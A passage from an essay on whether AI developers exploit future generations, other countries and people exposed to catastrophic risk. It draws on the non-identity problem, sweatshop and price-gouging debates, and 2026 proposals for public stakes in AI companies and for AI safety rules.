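| On a large bridge | $24 million | $10 million | +$14 million |

Only the first loan fails the test, because it leaves later residents worse off than no loan would. But the second is the better example of mutually advantageous exploitation. Later residents are glad to have the small bridge, yet they have also paid for a party held before they were born.

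Catastrophic risk from AI is mostly like the forest case, because a developer that skips a precaution saves the same amount whether or not anyone is born after 2100. But the developer still profits from future people's inability to refuse, as the factory profited from having neighbours who couldn't afford to sue. Whether future people had a claim to the precaution matters more than whether we call this exploiting them or exploiting our position.

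Share prices are more like the loan. Someone who sells a share today receives money for profits that customers will provide decades from now. On the earlier assumption of a 10% return and no growth, about 6% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, or $86 billion, comes from profits more than 30 years away, and many of those customers haven't been born. So people living now can receive money from future people, even if they can't receive their labour. Corvino argues more broadly, in *Why we need future generations*, that people living now benefit from future generations, who allow them to maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital. Neither benefit is unfair in itself, but an owner who sold shares at a high price because the company had locked later customers into bad terms would have profited at those customers' expense.

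### When a policy changes who is born

Even if the living clearly take too much, a puzzle called the non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom they wrong. In Rendall's example, a country builds nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. Deterrence keeps the peace for eight generations. Then a war kills two-thirds of the population, and everyone born afterwards struggles to survive in a polluted world. It seems obvious that the people who chose nuclear weapons did those later generations a grave injustice.

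But the choice also changed who met whom and when they had children. A child conceived at a different moment almost certainly comes from a different sperm or egg, and so is a different person. After a few generations, hardly anyone in the country would have existed under the other policy. If the country had chosen the larger army, the people born into the ruins would never have lived. So as long as their lives are worth living, the bomb has left none of them worse off.

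New technology can also change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. AI that changes where people work and how they meet would have the same effect.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices like the country's may not be wrong. Most philosophers find that hard to believe. Some say that what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, but then a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Others appeal to rights. *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson 2018) defends the view that being born into conditions below a decent minimum can wrong children without harming them. Rendall objects that theories based on basic needs don't explain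 why it would be wrong to leave later people much poorer than ourselves if their basic needs are still met.

### Does the fairness baseline solve the problem?

Exploitation theory looks promising here because it also compares people with the fairness baseline. Someone born into a ruined country might be glad to exist and still have received less than a fair share, just as the customer who overpaid for a snow shovel might still be glad to have it.

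However, Wertheimer could say that the store might have sold the same customer the same shovel for less. A fairer policy would not have given the people in the ruins better lives, because different people would have been born instead. They are more like the patient for whom the only available blood was unsuitable. If the fairness baseline is how well off a particular person would have been on fair terms, there is no baseline for people who would not have existed on those terms.

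Rendall avoids this by comparing classes of people. Suppose 1,000 people want 10 flats, and the law lets tenants give up their right to a habitable home. Some applicants will accept a slum to get ahead of the others. The ten who get flats are pleased, since otherwise someone else would probably have got theirs, but landlords do better than they should and tenants as a class do worse. Rendall thinks the same is true of future people, so we shouldn't treat the fact that they are glad to be alive as permission to take their share.

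One objection is that the 990 disappointed applicants are real people, whereas those who are never born lose nothing. Rendall replies that when touts buy up tickets for a baseball game and resell them to whoever will pay most, they take money that buyers as a class should have kept, even if the fans who miss out have no complaint.

This explains why the outcome is unfair, but not who has the grievance. Rendall calls such acts "impersonally unjust". That is close to Feinberg's idea of a free-floating evil, which Wertheimer used the fairness baseline to reject.

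The philosopher Hallie Liberto instead compares future people with existing ones. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand the child over as a slave. On Liberto's view, this is wrongful exploitation if it treats the child unfairly compared with people who already exist. If the couple are slaves themselves and their child will be a slave whatever they do, they don't exploit the child. Liberto's account handles both cases well and identifies a particular person who has a complaint. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may not cover choices that waste resources without benefiting the living, or choices made while new technology is making later people richer anyway.

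Whichever account is right, developers can't justify much by telling future people that they owe their existence to AI. Rendall notes that we all affect who is born, constantly, without asking for anything in return. Someone who delays your mother for five minutes in a supermarket may be the reason she had you and not another child, but you owe that person nothing. Taking part of future people's inheritance in return for their existence would be like a trustee taking a bribe to give a legacy to one heir instead of another.

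The non-identity problem also affects fewer complaints than it seems to. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, discusses Abelard Podgorski's principle that people can't complain that an act harmed them if they could not have existed without it and their existence is good for them. They can still complain about later acts that make their lives worse than they could have been. Someone born in 2045 might therefore have no complaint of harm about a model that a company trained in 2027, but could have one if the company was still running an unsafe system in 2065. And if an AI disaster struck in 2040, everyone over 14 would be someone already alive today.

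### People who would never be born

An exploitation complaint can cover people born into worse conditions, provided one of these answers to the non-identity problem works. It can't cover people who would never be born because a catastrophe had killed everyone, since they would receive no share, fair or unfair, and nobody would profit from dealing with them.

So a ruined world with a billion inhabitants would contain more victims of exploitation than an empty one, though that doesn't make extinction better. If the loss of future lives matters, it must be for a reason other than exploitation. Bostrom's figures also leave this loss out. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought we should favour "making people happy" but be neutral about "making happy people". Someone who agrees would object to extinction mainly because of the people it killed.

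Rendall's rules also give no weight to people who are never born. Under these rules, we should first minimise the proportion of lives not worth living, then bring existing people up to a decent minimum, and then maximise the proportion of new people who reach it. Rendall concludes that we must avoid even a small risk of permanent disaster, since it could impoverish a vast number of people. But this reason doesn't apply if the disaster means that nobody is born, because then no new person falls below the minimum.

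### Who is the victim when a population gets a bad deal?

A deal may affect the members of an existing population very differently. Suppose an AI project affects 100 people. Ninety gain 3 units each and ten lose 7 each, so the population has a net gain of 200 units, an average of 2 per person. Suppose also that a fair division with the developer would give the population 300 units, so the developer owes it another 100.

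| What happens to the missing 100 units | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Population's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps them | +3 | −7 | 200 |
| The population shares them equally | +4 | −6 | 300 |
| The ten receive all of them | +3 | +3 | 300 |

Both payments correct the division between the developer and the population. But sharing the payment equally still leaves ten people worse off than if the project had never happened, while giving those ten the whole payment leaves everyone 3 units better off. If the population were the only victim, there would be no reason to prefer one payment to the other.

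It makes more sense to treat individuals as the victims. The original deal simply harms the ten. Whether the other ninety have a complaint depends on who should have received the missing units. If all 100 should have gone to the ten, the ninety have lost nothing, even though the population as a whole got less than its share.

Even if only individuals can be victims, people may need to bargain as a group, because each member may gain by accepting terms that make things worse for the group. Rendall's tenants are in this position, as are communities competing to host a drug trial. Rendall adds that a rule against undercutting, such as a minimum wage, can protect workers as a class but keep some of them out of a job.

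The state can lose out too, for example if a health ministry pays an extortionate price for the only AI system that can read its scans, leaving patients and taxpayers to bear the loss. But the state can also help the exploiters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century French writers Charles Comte and Jean-Baptiste Say thought that unproductive classes used the government's power to take what productive classes made. Officials who traded their citizens' safety for a developer's investment, and kept the benefits for their allies, would fit this description.

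### Does a government's agreement settle the complaint?

Suppose the government of these 100 people accepts the original deal after a vote of 90 to 10. The vote helps answer the complaint that nobody asked them, but it doesn't make the terms fair, because ten people still lose 7 units each while everyone else gains. Under Hansson's rule, the developer and the government would still have to show that the system works to the advantage of each of the ten.

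Mulkeen considers an argument from Locke that people tacitly consent to their country's laws by living there and accepting the benefits. On this view, children would take on the public debt when they grow up. David Hume objected that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave is no freer than someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who can escape only by jumping into the sea. Mulkeen replies that people can consent without a reasonable alternative, as patients do when they agree to life-saving surgery.

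But emigrating wouldn't protect anyone from a global AI risk, so neither staying in their country nor using a chatbot shows that people accept that risk. Mulkeen also uses tacit consent to explain why an unfair public debt is exploitation and not theft. If that is right, people can consent to a deal and still be exploited by it.

Agreements between governments and developers could also bind people who are not yet born. Thomas Jefferson thought a generation could bind only itself, so every law should lapse after 19 years unless a majority voted to renew it. Madison replied that this would make government unstable, and that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people for much longer than 19 years. Jefferson's rule would suit an agreement to share AI profits, which later voters could renegotiate, but it would be little use if the agreement had already allowed a developer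 to release a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

Brouwer suggests appointing an ombudsman to act for future people. The ombudsman would have to guess what those people would want, and a right to comment alone would not limit the power of the living.

A government might sometimes have good reason to accept an unfair deal on behalf of future people. John Broome and Duncan Foley proposed a World Climate Bank, which would compensate living people for giving up fossil fuels, using borrowed money that future taxpayers would repay. They compare this to a city that pays another city upstream to stop polluting their river. If stopping costs the upstream city 20 units and saves the downstream city 100, a payment of 30 leaves the upstream city 10 units better off and the downstream city 70 units better off.

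Brouwer thinks such a scheme could still be exploitative, because the living would profit from their power over people who can't refuse. Broome accepts that it may be unjust but prefers it to doing nothing. A government could similarly borrow money to pay AI developers to take precautions. This might make future taxpayers much safer, but they could still object to paying developers not to endanger them.

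### Children and countries without frontier developers

Today's children already exist, so the non-identity problem doesn't weaken their complaints. But they can't vote or agree to terms, and they have the most years to lose. In the earlier example of a launch with a 30% risk of killing everyone, older people gained expected years of life while a young person lost some. Parents may accept a dangerous operation for a child's own good, but it is much harder to justify a government's decision to accept a danger to children mainly because older people will benefit.

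Everyone is young once, but Mulkeen compares letting today's children make up their losses later at the next generation's expense to a pyramid scheme, which collapses when there are too few new members. It also matters whether a policy affects an age group, which people pass through, or a birth cohort, to which they belong for life. If young workers always earned less than older ones, the difference might even out over a lifetime. But if AI eliminated the jobs in which one cohort would have learned its trade, its members might never catch up.

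Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their governments can't send inspectors into a developer's offices or order it to stop a project. The developer's home government could do both, but it answers to its own voters and benefits from the developer's taxes. Its approval doesn't settle the complaints of people elsewhere, just as a city upstream can't consent to pollution on behalf of a city downstream.

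A country without a frontier developer could, for example, promise not to claim compensation later in return for cheap access to AI. Its government might settle for very little if many of its citizens were desperately poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that one person in ten worldwide lives on less than about $3 a day. They also distinguish between the claim to benefit from advanced technology and a right to a say in its governance, and a country could secure the benefits without gaining a say.

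## Should unfair but beneficial dealings be banned, regulated or allowed?

A government may have good reason not to ban a deal even if it is unfair. Suppose a trader sells water to flood victims for $12 a bottle. If the police stop the sale and the trader drives home, the victims keep their $12 but have nothing to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Allen Wood's warning that preventing exploitation can mean "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". This is why Wertheimer separated the moral weight of exploitation (how wrong it is) from its moral force (what should be done about it).

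Some people go further and think the state may interfere only to prevent harm or protect rights. The trader arguably does no harm and violates no rights, so on this view the law should not interfere with the sale. But the same view could allow a law against endangering people, so it is a better defense of a developer's profits than of the developer's freedom to impose risk.

Zwolinski's *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* gives another reason for restraint. People who accept a sweatshop job are exercising their autonomy and showing that they prefer the job to their alternatives. Zwolinski thinks this gives them a moral claim against interference by governments and boycott groups. The fisherman with no internet connection never chose to bear AI risk, so a law that reduced that risk wouldn't override any choice of his.

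### Reasons to intervene anyway

People sometimes accept a bad deal because they don't know that a better one is available. For example, a sailor might pay $900 for a tow without knowing that the next boat charges $100. Stopping the first sale would help the sailor get what they wanted anyway, a cheap tow home. Philosophers call this kind of interference soft paternalism. Telling the sailor about the second boat would usually be enough. If there is no second boat, interference helps the sailor only if it lowers the first skipper's price.

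According to the strategic argument, a price cap can help the person being exploited. Suppose the law caps the price of a tow at $150. The tow costs the skipper $60, so the skipper can still make $90 by helping and makes nothing by sailing past. The sailor, who would have paid up to $1,000, gains $850 instead of $100. A $50 cap would hurt the sailor, because the skipper would lose money on the tow and have a reason to sail past. The argument also fails in a highly competitive market, where sellers can't afford to offer better terms.

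The state can also refuse to enforce a deal without forbidding it. Wood mentions courts that won't help lenders collect usurious interest, and a proposal to let women act as surrogate mothers without making the contract enforceable against them. Courts could similarly refuse to enforce a clause in which AI users give up their right to sue after a catastrophe. Users would keep the product, though the developer might charge more for it.

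Wood contrasts interference with redistribution, which makes people less vulnerable. Workers with a decent safety net can turn down a sweatshop job. The philosopher Stuart White objects that a basic income paid to everyone could itself be unfair, because people who chose not to contribute would live off those who did. That objection has little force against paying people for a risk someone else imposed on them. A larger problem is that cash doesn't let anyone refuse a global risk. To make people less vulnerable to an engineered pandemic, a government would have to pay for things like vaccines and better hospitals.

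### Do sweatshop rules help the workers?

Powell and Zwolinski's *The Ethical and Economic Case Against Sweatshop Labor* (2012) is the best-known recent defence of sweatshops. As its critics Coakley and Kates summarise it, the case against regulation is that sweatshops are better for workers than their alternatives and regulation would reduce sweatshop employment, so regulation would harm workers.

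The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone, because workers who keep their jobs may gain more than the others lose. Imagine a factory that employs 1,000 people at $5 a day in a town where other work pays $3. A new law raises the wage to $6, and the factory dismisses some of its workers.

| Workers dismissed | Total daily gain of those who stay | Total daily loss of those dismissed |
|---|---|---|
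| 100 | $900 | $200 |
| 400 | $600 | $800 |

The workers as a group gain if fewer than a third lose their jobs. If there is no other work in town, each dismissed worker loses $5 instead of $2, and the limit falls to a sixth. Even when the group gains, that does little for a dismissed worker who can no longer buy food.

Coakley and Kates add that better-paid workers spend more locally, which creates work for other people, and that spending on safer factories can also create jobs. They accept that jobs might disappear if higher prices led people to buy fewer clothes. Defenders of sweatshops think Coakley and Kates still understate the costs.

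The size of the job losses therefore matters more than whether there are any. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, studied campaigns against factories in Indonesia during the 1990s. Wages rose substantially in the targeted factories without a significant fall in employment, although profits fell and smaller factories became more likely to close. The strategic argument predicts this result if employers could have paid more all along. But activists chose companies with reputations to protect, so the findings may not apply to a law that covers every workshop in a country.

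### Price caps in an emergency

Price-gouging laws limit how much sellers can charge during an emergency. California, for example, generally forbids sellers from raising the price of essential goods by more than 10% after an emergency declaration, unless their costs have risen. Under such a rule, the hardware store could charge $16.50 for its $15 snow shovel, but not $30.

If the store has plenty of shovels, the cap works well, because the store still makes money on each sale. If it has 20 shovels and 50 customers, 30 customers will go without at any price. The cap then favours people who can queue early over people who can pay more, and neither group necessarily needs the shovels most.

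The strongest objection to price caps is that they can reduce supply. Suppose someone could bring 30 more shovels from another town at a cost of $22 each. A strict cap of $16.50 would keep those shovels out, but a cap that allowed for higher costs would not. Shortages can also harm people who aren't shopping for the scarce goods. Chakraborti and Roberts (2023) argue in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation* that price-gouging laws increased contact between shoppers early in the pandemic.

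Supporters of a price cap can answer that when snow has closed the roads, higher prices won't bring in more shovels for a day or two, so a short cap does little harm. The case for a cap would be stronger for software that protects hospitals during an AI-driven cyberattack. Its developer can copy it cheaply, so a lower price is less likely to cause a shortage.

### A required transfer in the AI project

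In the invented AI project, the developer has a net gain of 50 units and the people exposed to the risk have a net gain of 20. The law could require the developer to transfer some of its gain to them.

| Required transfer | Net gain of the developer | Net gain of the exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 15 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 5 | 65 |
| 55 | Project stops | 0 |

The project is still well worth doing if the law requires a transfer of 15 units. Any transfer above 50 would stop it, and the people exposed to the risk would lose the 20 units they would have had without a law.

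A regulator wouldn't know that the limit was 50. Suppose it thinks the developer's gain is equally likely to be 50 or 20. With a transfer of 15, the project goes ahead either way and the exposed get 35 in total. With a transfer of 45, they get 65 half the time and nothing the other half, when the project is stopped, for an average of 32.5. Taking 30% of the developer's gain would avoid this problem, because the transfer would be 15 or 6 and the project would go ahead in both cases. But the regulator would then have to measure the gain, which companies can disguise.

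The developer might also move abroad to escape the law. If moving costs 10 units, it would keep 40 by leaving but only 35 by staying. The people exposed to the risk would then lose the transfer and still bear the risk. No transfer above 10 units would work unless the law applied to every company that sold AI in the country, wherever it was based.

Exempting rivals causes a similar problem. On the earlier figures, if a comparable rival took over the developer's business, the people exposed to the risk would net 18, so the law would leave them 2 units worse off. If the rival were more careful, those people would net 28, and the law would have helped them by accident.

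So far, stopping the project has been bad for the people exposed because their expected loss was only 10 units. The next table changes only that loss.

| Expected loss of the exposed | Their net gain with no transfer | Could a transfer leave both sides better off than stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Yes, and both already are |
| 40 | −10 | Yes, if it is between 10 and 50 |
| 90 | −60 | No |

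When the loss is 40, the people exposed to the risk can safely make a tough demand, because they gain 10 units if the developer walks away. When the loss is 90, the project destroys more value than it creates and the law should stop it. But if the developer spent 15 units on precautions that reduced the loss from 90 to 40, some terms would again suit both sides. The right policy therefore depends on the size of the risk, which is what people disagree about most.

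### Public stakes in AI companies

Some proposals made in 2026 would change the division of the gain, and others would change how much risk people bear.

| Proposal | Effect on the division | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | Large shift towards Americans | Depends on how the fund votes |
| Voluntary 5% stakes | Smaller shift towards Americans | None directly |
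| Amodei's November plan | None directly | Testing, short waits and power to block training |
| Ban on superintelligence | Removes the gains from banned systems | Removes their risk, if nobody builds them elsewhere |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June. The bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half their stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders argues in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. The office estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

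That would take about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's value. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Since other shareholders would own half the stock, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit, so the $1,000 is mostly a hope.

The bill is also meant to give the public some control over AI. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. But the fund would also gain from growth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If millions of households came to rely on the $1,000, the commission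 could face a lot of pressure not to delay a profitable but dangerous model.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive companies offshore and put American AI at a disadvantage, though the bill includes rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax. The American Action Forum warns that having the government as a shareholder could reduce innovation and protect established companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

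The tax's effect on future investment is a serious problem. Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but Newsday reports that new companies would also have to pay it once they grew large enough. Suppose investors can put 20 units into a new company that has an even chance of being worth 50 or nothing. They expect to get back 25 on average, so the investment makes sense. If the state takes half of any successful company, they expect 12.5 and don't invest. If it takes 10%, they expect 22.5, which is still more than they put in.

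President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) writes that Sam Altman reportedly suggested each leading developer give 5% of its equity to American public funds. If the companies covered by Sanders's bill did this, the stakes would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that would give each American roughly $100. Companies are less likely to flee if giving is voluntary, but they also decide how much to give and what to ask for in return.

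Like the other American funds already mentioned, neither would pay people in the rest of the world.

A government could also compete with developers instead of owning part of them. Furendal discusses AI models that the state would provide at a reasonable fixed price, and prizes that would repay companies for inventions and make the resulting models free to use. Competition from a public model would limit what private developers could charge, without the need for a price cap, but it would reduce the risk only if the public model's builders were more careful than their rivals. Furendal also warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership in a state without democratic control.

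### Rules about the risk itself

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes rules on how developers build AI but none on how the profits are divided. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

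As a rough estimate from Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, a 90-day wait would reduce it to about 48.7%. About 0.6% of people would die of other causes during that time, so the wait would be only slightly better than not waiting. It would be far more beneficial if testers used the time to find a serious fault.

A common rule also helps with the prisoner's dilemma, since a careful developer would no longer fall behind a careless domestic competitor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. That is a reasonable worry about any rule proposed by an industry leader. If testing costs every company the same amount, it burdens small companies more. Rules meant to reduce the risk could therefore also protect large developers' profits. The government could reduce this effect by scaling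 the requirements to the power of the model. But the tests might still be necessary even if Anthropic benefits from them.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

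The usual objection to banning exploitation is that a ban takes away the victim's best option. That objection applies to a ban on superintelligence only if the people exposed to the risk would gain on balance from its development. If their expected loss is like the 90 units in the table, a ban is the best policy. If it is closer to 10, a ban would sacrifice cures and other benefits that safer development might have brought. A ban in one country could also leave the risk in place if developers moved abroad or foreign rivals continued. But a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban and can't undo a catastrophe, which is a good reason to prefer too much caution to too little when the estimates are this uncertain.

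### Putting things right afterwards

Undoing an exploitative deal is often the wrong remedy. Malmqvist and Szigeti discuss a case in *Exploitation and Remedial Duties* in which a hiker with a snakebite pays another hiker $10,000 for an antidote that normally costs $10. Returning to the situation before the sale would leave the bitten hiker to die. Malmqvist and Szigeti think the seller should instead return whatever exceeds a fair price, which would be $9,990 if $10 is fair.

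They don't think the money is enough, because the seller treated the other hiker's desperation as a chance to get rich. The seller should also apologise and ask for forgiveness. In a continuing relationship, such as between an employer and a worker, the exploiter should be willing to renegotiate and give the other side influence over the terms. A tax can move money from AI developers to the public, but it can't replace an apology or a willingness to renegotiate.

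People other than the exploiter may have to help put exploitation right. Malmqvist and Szigeti imagine a clothing factory that exploits its workers. Shoppers who buy the clothes may benefit innocently, while a government that ignores its own labour laws knowingly contributes to the exploitation. A multinational that plans production with the factory collaborates in the exploitation, so the two must put it right together. If one refuses, the other should pressure it and perhaps cover some of its share. A cloud company that helped a developer plan an exploitative project could have the same duty, but someone who merely owned a few of the developer's shares wouldn't be a collaborator.

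Berkey thinks a sweatshop also wrongs the applicants it turns away, and argues that by Malmqvist and Szigeti's own reasoning it should apologise to them too. These applicants may also have a claim to some of the money. Working long hours strengthens the workers' claim, but the rejected applicants are often even poorer.

Suppose two towns bid for a data centre, and the winner receives 10 units less than a fair payment. Malmqvist and Szigeti's approach would give the 10 units to the host, whereas Berkey's could divide them between the towns. The host has the better claim, because the other town would have received nothing even if the developer had made a fair payment. Berkey could reply that both towns had an interest in fair terms when they bid. That is a good reason to apologise to both, but only the host provided the land and electricity.

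The fisherman never bid for anything, and his position also differs from the snakebitten hiker's. Undoing the sale would leave the hiker worse off, but if the fisherman gets nothing from AI, he would want to go back to the situation before the developer put him in danger.
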